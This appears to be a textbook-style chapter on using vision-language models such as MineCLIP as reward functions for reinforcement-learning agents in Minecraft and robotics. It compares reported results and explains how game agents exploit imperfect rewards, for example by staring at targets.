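Self-imitation can't begin until the agent has a success to copy, and a milestone reward needs a designer who already knows the route. But people have filmed themselves doing almost everything in Minecraft, often while talking about what they're doing. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) used these videos in *MineDojo* to train MineCLIP, a network that measures how well a short video clip matches a sentence. An agent given the task "shear a sheep" earns a reward when its view of the game matches those words. VPT learned players' actions from similar videos, but MineCLIP supplies only a reward, so the agent still has to discover the actions itself.

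### Learning which caption goes with which picture

MineCLIP builds on CLIP, an OpenAI model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one network that turns pictures into embeddings (lists of numbers) and another that turns texts into embeddings with the same number of entries. To compare a picture with a text, CLIP scales both embeddings to length 1, multiplies their matching entries and adds the products. The sum is their similarity, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. If embeddings had only two numbers, a picture at (0.8, 0.6) and a caption at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A caption at (−0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 with the same picture.

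Before training, these similarities are arbitrary. Training uses 400 million pictures from the web, each with its accompanying text. For each batch of pairs, the program computes the similarity of every picture with every caption, then adjusts both networks so that each picture is most similar to its own caption.

Suppose a batch contains a cow, a sheep and a boat, and the picture of the cow has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with the sheep's and 0.20 with the boat's. The program turns these into probabilities with

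pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ),

where s is a similarity and τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences count. Training adjusts τ too. With τ = 0.05, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right caption, here −log 0.67, or about 0.4. Reducing it raises the cow picture's similarity with its own caption and lowers the other two, the sheep's most of all because it is the closest rival. The program also does the same in the other direction, matching each caption with the pictures.

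Researchers call this contrastive training. It needs no hand-made labels, because the other captions in the batch serve as wrong answers for each picture. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each picture had 32,767 wrong captions. Since the text network accepts any sentence, CLIP can compare a picture with a description that never appeared in training.

### From captions to commentary

Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos, totaling 33 years. They searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items, and extracted 640,000 short clips (8 to 16 seconds), each paired with the words spoken around that moment. They started from CLIP's trained networks and retrained only the last two layers of each. Another small network combines the embeddings of 16 frames into one embedding for the whole clip. The main version of this network can use the order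 of the frames, while a simpler version averages them.

The pairs are noisy, because players often talk about one thing while doing another. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, found that most of the videos were no use for learning the game's basic concepts. They also point out that Fan and colleagues never released the exact set of clips, so other researchers can use the finished model but can't retrain it.

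During play, MineCLIP computes the reward from the agent's latest 16 frames. At Minecraft's usual 20 steps per second, these frames cover less than a second, compared with 8 to 16 seconds in training. An untrained agent also jerks its view around in a way that no human player does. Fan and colleagues found that this jerking seriously degraded the reward, so they added a small penalty for abrupt changes in the agent's action probabilities.

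### Turning similarity into a reward

Similarity by itself makes a poor reward because it may hardly differ between a useful view and a useless one. Fan and colleagues therefore compare the agent's frames with the task sentence and with several sentences describing other tasks. The formula above gives the probability P that the task sentence is the one that matches. With N sentences in all, a random guess would be right with probability 1/N, and the reward is

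r = max(P − 1/N, 0).

The table shows this calculation for the task "shear a sheep" and three other sentences, using invented similarities and a temperature of 0.05. With four sentences, the chance level is 1/4.

| What the agent sees | "Shear a sheep" | "Milk a cow" | "Hunt a sheep" | "Hunt a cow" | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sheep, close up | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
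| A cow | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Empty sky | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |

The sky is two thirds as similar to the task sentence as the sheep is, but its reward is zero because it matches the other sentences just as well. The cow's probability is below chance, which would give a penalty of 0.16, but the cut-off raises the reward to zero.

The weakness of this formula is that an agent can earn 0.25 at every step by standing still and watching the sheep. Fan and colleagues found that when the target didn't move, the raw probability led agents to stare at it without approaching. For such tasks they used the change in probability instead, r = P now − P one step earlier. Over an episode these changes add up to the last probability minus the first, so staring earns nothing. This is undiscounted potential-based shaping with P as the potential, except that the program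 doesn't subtract the final potential when the episode ends. The agent had no other reward on these tasks, so subtracting it would have left nothing to learn from.

They compared the formulas on four tasks with farm animals. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | With the chance level subtracted and the cut-off | Raw probability | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
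| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Subtracting a constant and cutting off at zero makes a surprisingly large difference. Fan and colleagues use the cut-off because they consider probabilities below chance too uncertain to use. These changes may also matter because, with the raw probability, an agent earns about 1/N per step even when it looks at nothing relevant, and it loses this steady reward when a success ends the episode.

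The change in probability likely fails here because it is noisy. If P rises from 0.25 to 0.50 over the 50 steps it takes to reach a cow, the average change is 0.005 per step. Random errors of 0.05 in each estimate of P would be ten times as large.

### Eight tasks with animals and monsters

The main experiment has twelve tasks in three groups of four, with one agent for each group. Eight of the tasks involve animals or monsters, and the simulator can check whether the agent has succeeded at these. On those eight, the MineCLIP agent also gets a reward for success.

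Fan and colleagues compared the MineCLIP agent with agents rewarded only for success, by the original CLIP, or by a dense reward written by hand. For milking a cow, the hand-written reward was 200 for the milk, plus 10 for every block by which the agent beat its closest approach so far, so pacing back and forth earned nothing extra. For hunting, the agent also earned 5 for each hit, and each hit reset the closest approach so that the agent would earn more by chasing the animal. The hand-written reward relied on distances measured by simulated laser beams, while MineCLIP needs only the picture on the screen.

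All the agents had the same network and trained with PPO and self-imitation. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each. The number after ± is the spread between runs.

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Success only | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
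| Shear a sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 ± 33.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MineCLIP clearly beats a reward given only for success. It also beats the hand-written reward on both cow tasks, but loses to it on the other six. Fan and colleagues count three wins, but the third, on the zombie task, came from a simpler version of MineCLIP that averages its frames. That version scored 72.3% on the zombie task and 0.0% on hunting a cow.

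The spider is the only target that agents often learned to beat without guidance. Spiders and zombies attack the player, so an agent with a diamond sword and full armour only has to swing at whatever arrives. Success still depends heavily on luck. The zombie average of 8.8%, with a spread of 12.4, is consistent with one run at about 26% and two at zero.

The agent with the original CLIP never succeeded at any task, including fighting the spider. Fan and colleagues imply that it also got the reward for success when they call CLIP's signals "worse than no shaping reward at all". If so, the added reward taught it to do something other than fight. They suspect the problem is that Minecraft's blocky animals look too little like real ones.

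A much simpler experiment supports this explanation. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the original CLIP as the only reward for the car that has to climb out of a valley. With the usual plain drawing, they couldn't train a successful agent. When they added realistic textures to the car and the mountain, agents succeeded every time with most of the settings they tried.

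MineCLIP needs only a new sentence for each new task, whereas a hand-written reward has to be redesigned. To test this, Fan and colleagues took an agent trained on all twelve tasks and gave it two new ones. It initially hunted a pig in 1.3% of episodes and collected string from a spider in 1.6%. Further training with the MineCLIP reward, about 5% of the original amount, raised these rates to 46.0% and 36.5%. New agents that received only this short training reached 0.0% and 12.5%. The reward carried over to new sentences, but it worked quickly only for an agent that already knew how to hunt.

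### What self-imitation added

The agents rewarded only for success also used self-imitation, so the table is also a test of that method. Even with it, they succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on six of the eight tasks, or about twice in 600 test episodes.

Fan and colleagues store an episode if it succeeds or if its return is at least two standard deviations above the buffer average for these tasks. The agent copies the stored actions, drawing successful episodes most often and failed ones in proportion to their return. An agent rewarded only for success has nothing to copy until it first succeeds, as on the Atari game Venture. MineCLIP gives different returns to different failures, so the agent can copy the better ones. It might also copy an episode it spent staring at a sheep, as Jia and Chen's robot arms copied their own hovering.

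Fan and colleagues also published learning curves for agents trained without self-imitation. They describe self-imitation as dramatically improving the final result, stability and speed of training. Learning from fewer episodes saves a lot of computation because MineCLIP has 150 million parameters and has to run at every step the agent takes in training.

But self-imitation isn't essential. Jiang and colleagues trained agents with the released MineCLIP model and left out self-imitation and the penalty on abrupt actions, because their version of PPO already did well. Their agents milked cows in 84.1% of episodes. The benefit Fan and colleagues saw may therefore depend on their PPO setup.

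### Is it as good as a hand-written reward?

Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards, citing a paired t-test on the eight tasks' success rates with no significant difference (p = 0.40). But this doesn't show that the two perform equally well, because eight tasks are too few to rule out a large gap. The hand-written rewards lead by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 27-point lead for them to a 12-point lead for MineCLIP.

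The individual figures are also uncertain. For milking a cow, two runs at about 91% and one at 12% would produce the reported average of 64.5 and spread of 37.1. The hand-written reward's results varied just as much. The claim depends most on hunting a cow, MineCLIP's only clear win. Without that task, the hand-written reward leads by 13.4 points.

Later results cast doubt on that win. The next table compares the original success rates with those of the agent that Fan and colleagues trained on all twelve tasks, and with those from Jiang and colleagues, who trained a separate agent for each task and averaged four runs.

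| Task | Four tasks per agent | All twelve tasks | One task per agent, by Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 91.5 | 84.1 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 73.5 | 73.2 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 46.8 | 11.6 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 72.1 | 82.7 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 27.1 | 57.4 |

The best and worst results for cows and sheep nearly swap between the two teams. Shearing goes from failure to success, and the success rate for hunting a cow falls from 83.5% to 11.6%. This shows that the success rate on a single task reflects the training set-up at least as much as the reward. Neither team necessarily made a mistake, since their set-ups differ in many ways.

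The twelve-task agent learned by copying successful episodes that the earlier agents had stored, so the buffer must have contained successful shearing episodes, even though the original agent sheared a sheep only 12.1% of the time. That agent's four tasks may have interfered with one another, since hunting and shearing require different actions on the same animal. The new agent averages 43.1% over the eight tasks, compared with 44.6% for the hand-written rewards. This supports "competitive" better than the t-test does, although the new agent had an extra stage of training.

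Hunting is hard because the animal runs away when hit, so the agent has to chase it and strike again. Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to hunt four kinds of animal and found that MineCLIP barely helped. Agents trained with it killed a cow in 3.8% of episodes, a sheep in 5.3%, a pig in 2.3% and a chicken in none, compared with 0.0%, 2.5%, 0.5% and 0.5% for agents rewarded only for success. Jiang and Lu report that agents trained on the MineCLIP reward tend to "stare at" an animal from a distance.

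Jiang and Lu go too far in explaining this by saying that the reward is uncorrelated with the distance to the animal. The reward tends to rise as the agent approaches, but unreliably. Jiang and colleagues, from the same laboratory, measured a correlation of 0.62 between the reward and the cow's size on the screen (on a roughly logarithmic scale).

Staring isn't the best policy even with this reward. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, a success earned a reward of 100, and the MineCLIP reward was multiplied by 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that got a MineCLIP reward of 0.25, before scaling, at every step forever would collect a discounted total of only 2.5. But an agent that has never killed a cow has never received the 100, and staring is easy to learn, so the MineCLIP reward can trap the agent in the same way as the apples near the start of a maze.

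### When the reward also does the marking

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) notes that MineCLIP only supplements a reward for success on the eight animal and monster tasks. The other four tasks test whether it can replace the task reward. Fan and colleagues call them creative tasks, meaning that no simple program can check whether the agent has succeeded. The four are to find an ocean, find a Nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game), dig a hole, and lay carpet in a house.

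Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to judge success, counting an episode as successful if its average score was above a threshold. This is circular, because an agent that had learned to get high scores without doing the task would look successful.

MineCLIP's judgments of success were compared with those of human judges, who picked out 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each task. Agreement is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of episodes MineCLIP labeled successful that really were with the share of all successful episodes that it identified. Perfect agreement scores 100, while labeling every episode a success would score 67.

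| Task | Success rate with MineCLIP reward | With original CLIP reward | MineCLIP's agreement with people | Original CLIP's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 26.3 ± 32.6 | 98.7 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 9.9 ± 14.1 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Dig a hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 0.0 | 99.4 | 80.6 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 54.1 |

This makes it likely that the agents really did dig holes, but agreement on a fixed set of episodes is weak evidence about an agent that has trained for a long time to raise the score. If the model gives high scores to some odd behaviour, the agent will tend to learn it, and the 200 episodes may contain no example of it. For this reason, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FOUNDER* that a learned reward does more harm by scoring bad behaviour highly than by missing good behaviour.

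Jiang and colleagues found a case of this. Their agent, trained to hunt a chicken, learned to keep looking at the sky, apparently because the released MineCLIP model gives the sky a high score for that task's sentence. The agent's success rate was 0.0% because the simulator counted dead chickens. If success had been measured by MineCLIP's score, some of those episodes might have counted as successes.

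The original CLIP's results also show that judging finished episodes is easier than guiding an agent. Its labels for which episodes contained a hole matched human labels fairly well, with a score of 80.6, but the agent trained on its reward never dug a hole.

MineCLIP's agreement with people is also lower on more complicated tasks. Fan and colleagues tested five tasks on YouTube clips, and the score ranged from 95.9 for riding a minecart down to 63.7 for building a house. In *MCU*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested MineCLIP on a harder problem, picking the better of two attempts at the same task, as judged by experienced players. Over 236 pairs, MineCLIP's average score was 34.6, while a system based on OpenAI's general model GPT-4o scored 84.0. This suggests that MineCLIP's score is a poor guide to how well an agent did a task. It doesn't contradict the earlier figures, because those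 measured how well MineCLIP tells success from failure, which is a different problem.

The creative results are difficult to check independently. Jiang and colleagues wanted to repeat the digging task but found that the thresholds for success had never been published, so they could only plot the success rate for a range of possible thresholds.

### Targets close at hand

Fan and colleagues placed the animals near the agent and gave it the right tool, such as an empty bucket for milking. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the animal appeared within 7 to 10 blocks of the agent, much closer than trees usually are on Minecraft's plains. These experiments therefore leave out most of the searching, the stage where an agent without rewards stays near its starting point.

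MineCLIP helps little with that search because its score depends on what is on the screen. While no sheep is in view, the agent's frames match "shear a sheep" about as well as they match anything else, and the reward stays near zero. Finding an ocean or a portal does require search, and those results varied the most. For the ocean, the average and spread are consistent with one run succeeding about 98% of the time and two succeeding near 1%. The agent trained on all twelve tasks had successful episodes to copy, and it found the ocean 95.1% of the time.

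The twelve tasks did not include diamond mining, although it is one of MineDojo's 1,581 tasks with an automatic check. The agents could not have attempted it, because Fan and colleagues had removed crafting from the agents' list of actions. A sentence such as "obtain a diamond" would also give little guidance to an agent that has yet to chop its first tree.

Fan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way around this. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write instructions for some of the longer tasks. Its nine steps for a gold pickaxe begin with finding trees and cutting them down. MineCLIP could use each step in turn as its sentence, though the reward would then rely on a list of milestones again, this time written by a language model.

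## After MineCLIP: better similarity scores and rewards written as code

An agent trained on the MineCLIP reward often watches an animal from a distance instead of walking up to it. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the score, which is about equally high whenever the target is anywhere in view and so hardly depends on the agent's progress on the task. Some researchers have since tried to make the score rise with progress. Others have dropped similarity and had a language model write the reward as code.

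### CLIP4MC: a score that rises as the target gets bigger

An animal looks larger on the screen as the agent gets closer, so Jiang and colleagues use its apparent size as a stand-in for progress. They estimate the size with MineCLIP, whose image network divides each frame into small patches. They change the network's last layer so that it outputs an embedding for every patch instead of one for the whole frame. The patches that match the word "cow" show roughly where the cow is.

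Their model, CLIP4MC, has the same design as MineCLIP and also learns by matching clips with captions. They first tried giving less weight to pairs in which the target was small. This didn't work, because training still separated right pairs from wrong ones. They then decided to mislabel some pairs on purpose. If the target fills less than a share τ of the frame, the program swaps the clip for a random other clip with probability

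P = 0.5 · max(1 − size / τ, 0).

Suppose τ is 10%. A cow that fills at least 10% of the frame always keeps its caption. One that fills 5% loses it 25% of the time, and one that fills 1% loses it 45% of the time. A network trained on these labels learns to give distant cows a lower score. The limit of 0.5 keeps at least half of the pairs correct, so the model can still learn to recognize cows.

Jiang and colleagues also cleaned the training data. They made new transcripts, cut the videos at scene changes and kept the clips that best matched their captions. To separate the effect of cleaning from that of swapping, they trained another copy of MineCLIP on the cleaned clips without swapping. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four runs of a million steps.

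| Task | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP on cleaned clips | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 |
| Milk a cow | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2 | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Fight a spider | 82.7 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4 | 63.6 | 70.4 |

Nearly all the benefit is in hunting, where the agent has to approach the animal repeatedly. For hunting a cow, the released model's average and standard error are consistent with one run at about 45% success and three near zero, while CLIP4MC's four runs all ended fairly close to 40%. The new score therefore seems to make success more reliable without raising the best result. The correlation between the reward and the cow's size on the screen rose from 0.62 to 0.81.

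Jiang and colleagues also suggest that a model can be better at matching videos with captions but give a worse reward. When they stopped selecting clips by the size of the target, the model became slightly better at retrieving the right caption, but success at hunting a cow fell from 17.3% to 12.1%. The evidence is weak because both averages have standard errors above 10 points and success at shearing rose slightly.

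### Rewarding the target's size directly

Jiang and Lu leave out the comparison with the whole sentence. GPT-4 picks out the target from an instruction such as "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword". The modified MineCLIP then marks each patch of the screen with m = 1 if it probably shows a cow and m = 0 otherwise. The reward is

r = the average of m · k over all patches,

where the weight k is close to 1 in the middle of the screen and falls to about a third at the edges. The table compares this reward with MineCLIP's at three moments in one episode, as the agent walked towards a cow.

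| Frame | MineCLIP reward | Reward for the target's size |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.856 | 0.029 |
| 35 | 0.574 | 0.046 |
| 45 | 0.600 | 0.071 |

An agent can still collect this reward by standing and staring at the cow, but it earns the most by standing close with the cow in the middle of its view. In Minecraft, an attack hits whatever is under the crosshair at the centre of the screen, so an agent in this position is also aiming at the cow.

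Agents trained with this reward killed a cow in 71.3% of episodes, a sheep in 68.8%, a pig in 58.3% and a chicken in 29.5%. In the same tests, the success rate with the MineCLIP reward was never above 5.3%. Jiang and Lu also tried a novelty bonus based on how unfamiliar the MineCLIP embedding of each view was. Its success rate was 28.8% for sheep, with large differences between runs, and less than 5% for the other three animals. The extra weight on the centre matters when there are several targets. With two cows nearby, removing it cut the success rate from 67.0% to 14.5%, probably because the agent tried to keep both cows in view and approached neither.

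This reward doesn't depend on the verb, so "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" earn the same amount at every step, and the agent can learn the difference only from the reward for success. It also requires an object to look at, which a task like building a house doesn't provide.

The map of marked patches is also useful as an input. Jiang and Lu trained agents to hunt four kinds of animal, showing them the map instead of the text instruction. When tested on four kinds of creature they had never hunted, these agents killed the target in 48.1% of episodes, compared with about 12% for agents that received text embeddings.

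### The MineCLIP reward on longer tasks

In all these hunting tests, the target started nearby. Yuan and colleagues tried the MineCLIP reward on the 40 longer tasks they had used for Plan4MC. Their comparison agent, like the agents of Fan and colleagues, learned with PPO, self-imitation and the MineCLIP reward.

| Group of tasks | PPO, self-imitation and MineCLIP reward | Plan4MC |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting trees | 0.003 | 0.417 |
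| Mining stone | 0.026 | 0.293 |
| Mining ore | 0.000 | 0.267 |
| Interacting with animals | 0.171 | 0.320 |

The two agents differ in many ways besides the reward. Plan4MC uses a planner to choose among separately trained skills, including its finding skill, and it learned most of them with the target close by. The other agent had to learn each task as a whole from wherever it started. However, it trained for 7 million steps on each task, as many as Plan4MC used for all its skills together, and a program crafted items for it as soon as it had the ingredients.

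Plan4MC also uses the MineCLIP reward, which is the only added reward for milking, shearing and placing objects. For killing animals, Yuan and colleagues found that it didn't encourage the agent enough to chase and strike, so they added rewards for getting closer and for each hit. A hit earned 90 if the animal was in the centre of the view and 1 otherwise. For logs and stone, they used only the distance reward.

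The limits of the MineCLIP reward are clearest in the ten animal tasks. Four of them only require getting milk, wool, beef or mutton directly from an animal. On these, the agent with the MineCLIP reward succeeded 41% of the time on average, not far behind Plan4MC's 53%. The other six require further steps, such as making a bed or cooking the meat, and the agent succeeded at them 1% of the time, compared with 18% for Plan4MC. The reward is based on less than a second of video, which is enough to recognize shearing but too short to track progress through a plan.

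Yuan and colleagues also compared rewards for a single skill, milking a cow, using PPO and three runs for each reward. They report that the MineCLIP reward and a reward for getting closer to the cow both helped. The task was easy and the cow was nearby, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two rewards is better for longer tasks.

### Auto MC-Reward: a language model writes the reward

Distance rewards work well, but somebody has to write them for each task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, gave this job to GPT-4. Their program works as follows:

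1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the game and writes a reward function in Python. The code can use the distance and direction of the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, and the agent's health and past positions.
2. GPT-4 checks the code against the instructions and revises it, up to three times.
3. The agent trains with this reward and plays some test episodes.
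4. GPT-4 reads the last 32 steps of ten failed episodes, suggests what went wrong and rewrites the code. The cycle then repeats.

The code returns a number S for success or death and a number D for guidance along the way. Only their signs count:

reward = sign(S) + 0.1 · sign(D).

GPT-4 therefore doesn't have to choose the size of the rewards, but it can make other mistakes. In one published example, the agent starts deep underground with an iron pickaxe and has to find diamond ore. GPT-4's first draft swapped the two weights, so a step towards a diamond counted ten times as much as reaching it. The draft also compared the agent's health with an earlier value that it had never stored. The final version has neither error.

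Some problems appeared only in training. An early reward for moving led the agent to walk back and forth, so GPT-4 changed the reward to favour places the agent hadn't visited. Many agents then died in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent responded by looking at the floor or the ceiling, which kept lava out of view but also stopped it from searching for diamonds. A penalty for looking too far up or down fixed this, and the agent learned to turn and dig in another direction.

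The finished code adds 1 to D for a step towards a diamond and subtracts 1 for a step away. It also subtracts 1 if lava is in view, 1 if the agent has lost health and 2 if it is looking too far up or down. A step towards a diamond with lava in view therefore gives D = 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent earns no reward.

This process doesn't check whether the new reward changes the best policy, and in at least one case it does. The published code for walking up to a cow adds 1 to D whenever the agent moves, even if no cow is in sight, so the agent earns 0.1 per step for wandering. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues use, wandering forever has a discounted return of 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. Reaching the cow earns 1.1, and if that ends the episode, the agent gets nothing more. The best policy is then to keep walking and avoid cows, much like the agent that paces in the small maze. Their agents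 did learn to approach cows, perhaps because training lasted only 256,000 frames (less than four hours of play) and included a penalty for moving away from a pretrained policy.

### Five rewards from the same starting point

Li and colleagues also compared their reward with most of the other remedies. Every agent started from the same policy, trained to play by imitation. The tasks were to find diamond ore underground, or to walk up to a tree or a cow on the plains. The table gives success rates in percent.

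| Training after imitation | Diamond ore | Tree | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
| Reward for success only | 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.6 |
| With a curiosity bonus | 39.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
| With self-imitation | 39.7 | 42.5 | 23.5 |
| With the MineCLIP reward | 40.5 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| With GPT-4's reward code | 45.2 | 73.4 | 56.3 |

Agents trained with a reward only for success nearly lost their ability to find diamonds. Li and colleagues saw these agents get stuck, for example by looking up constantly, which kept them from breaking the rock in front of them. The training also included an entropy bonus, which may have made the agents lose what they had learned because they received so little other reward.

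Curiosity, self-imitation and MineCLIP made almost no difference underground. Li and colleagues point out that the scenes there look much alike, so MineCLIP gives them similar scores. On the plains, where a tree stands out, the MineCLIP reward worked well. These agents only had to reach the tree and already knew how to walk, so this doesn't contradict Yuan and colleagues' near-zero result for cutting trees.

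GPT-4's reward code did best on all three tasks, but it used exact distances from the simulator during training, while MineCLIP used only the picture. Li and colleagues didn't include a human-written reward that used the same distances, so the results don't show how good GPT-4 is at designing rewards. They also didn't report how much the results varied between runs.

Revising GPT-4's code helped agents find diamond ore more often. With its first attempt, unchecked and unrevised, they found the ore 35.1% of the time, less often than before the extra training. Checking the code raised this to 40.5%, analysing failures without the check raised it to 43.1%, and doing both raised it to 45.2%.

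Li and colleagues then used their rewards to improve four stages of the full route to a diamond: logs, cobblestone, iron ore and the diamond.

| Where the agent starts | Imitation only | With GPT-4's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| Plains | 0% | 28.1% |

Most of the success in the forest comes from imitation. The agent learned from about 153 hours of recordings made by another program. That program has handwritten controls, reads the positions of blocks directly and gets a diamond 55% of the time. Its recordings follow the usual route to a diamond, so the agent didn't have to discover that route. The agent's network also started from VPT's. On the plains, the same pretraining method produced an agent that couldn't get past the first log. The new rewards got it to the trees, and the skills it had copied could then take it further.

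### Similarity rewards outside Minecraft

Similarity works better as a reward when the goal is to hold a pose, because rewarding the robot at every step for matching the description then rewards the task itself. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot using only the similarity between its image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned to kneel, sit in the lotus position, stand up, raise its arms and do the splits, and succeeded in 100% of episodes for each. An episode counted as a success if a human judged the robot to be in the right pose at least half of the time.

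The method depends on what CLIP can recognize. The robot never learned to cross its arms, and it put its hands on its hips in only 64% of episodes, probably because both poses look much like ordinary standing. With the simulator's original colours and camera, it knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. The size of the CLIP model mattered even more, since the robot knelt every time with the largest public model and never with three smaller ones.

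Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant details from the score by adding a neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot". If s, g and b are the embeddings of the picture, the goal and the neutral sentence, all of length 1, the reward is

R = 1 − ½ · ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where p is the point closest to s on the line through b and g. With α = 0, this is the ordinary similarity. A larger α removes more of whatever doesn't distinguish a kneeling robot from any other robot. For kneeling, this brought the reward closer to human judgments, especially with the smaller models.

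*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a reward for change instead of position:

r = (F(s) − F(s₀)) · (L(x) − L(x₀)).

F and L are CLIP's image and text embeddings, s₀ is the first frame of the episode, and x₀ is the opposite of the instruction x, such as "close microwave" for "open microwave". Anything that stays the same throughout the episode cancels out. This reward was good enough to pretrain a robot policy for picking up a cup, though another pretrained model gave more consistent results.

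*RoboCLIP* (2023) compares a video of the whole episode with a description or a single demonstration, and gives one reward based on how well they match. The agent can't accumulate reward by waiting in a good spot, but it has to learn which of its actions led to the reward.

### Rewards for things the agent hasn't done

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, as Wang and colleagues do, that false positives do more harm than missed successes. They tested models that score how well an agent's behaviour matches an instruction. Scores often stayed high when they played the video backwards, put "do not" in front of the instruction, cut off part of the task or changed the order of its steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents got rewards for falling off cliffs.

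To compare the two kinds of error, they built an artificial reward based on the real subgoals. One version left out some of the subgoals, and another rewarded them all but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at some irrelevant places. The irrelevant rewards lowered the final score more, because they drew the agent to places that didn't help with the task, whereas missing rewards only made the reward sparser.

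Their remedy is to give each reward only once, when the similarity passes a threshold, and to reduce rewards that come too often:

r = max(1 − f, 0) if the similarity is above the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

Here f is the share of steps on which the same instruction passed the threshold in the previous round of training. If "climb the ladder" passed on 30% of steps, it now earns 0.7. The threshold is set so that most examples of real success still pass.

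The next table gives results for PPO with different added rewards in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The score reflects success across subtasks. The similarity reward here is computed from single frames.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
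| Corrected similarity | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Corrected similarity and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Without the correction, the similarity reward did worse than no added reward in all three games. Huang and colleagues mostly measure their improvement against this weak baseline. Compared with novelty alone, the corrected reward added a lot in Montezuma's Revenge and very little in MiniGrid. In Crafter, every agent with a similarity reward did worse than plain PPO. The method also needs an expert's list of instructions for each game. A reward given once for each completed instruction is a milestone reward, except that a model detects when the agent has reached the milestone.

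According to Huang and colleagues, *FuRL* (2024) handles unreliable rewards by training a second policy that explores alongside the one that pursues the reward. But false positives don't always ruin training. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* reports that agents trained only on a reward from unmodified CLIP also improved on the real task and showed no sign of exploiting the reward in the time they trained.

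### General models as judges

Newer methods use general vision-language models, which can describe a picture or answer questions about it, but these models can also produce rewards that are too high. In *Reward-Zero* (2026), such a model writes a caption for the current scene, and a text model measures how similar the caption is to the goal. When the goal was written as an instruction, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", the vision-language model tended to repeat those words in its caption before the robot had done anything, so the similarity was high from the start. Describing the end state instead ("The cabinet drawer is fully open") avoided this.

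*Reward-Zero* uses the similarity as a potential, Φ. If Φ is too high by the same amount everywhere, potential-based shaping removes nearly all of the error. An echoed instruction is worse because it raises Φ most at the start, so the agent gains little by opening the drawer.

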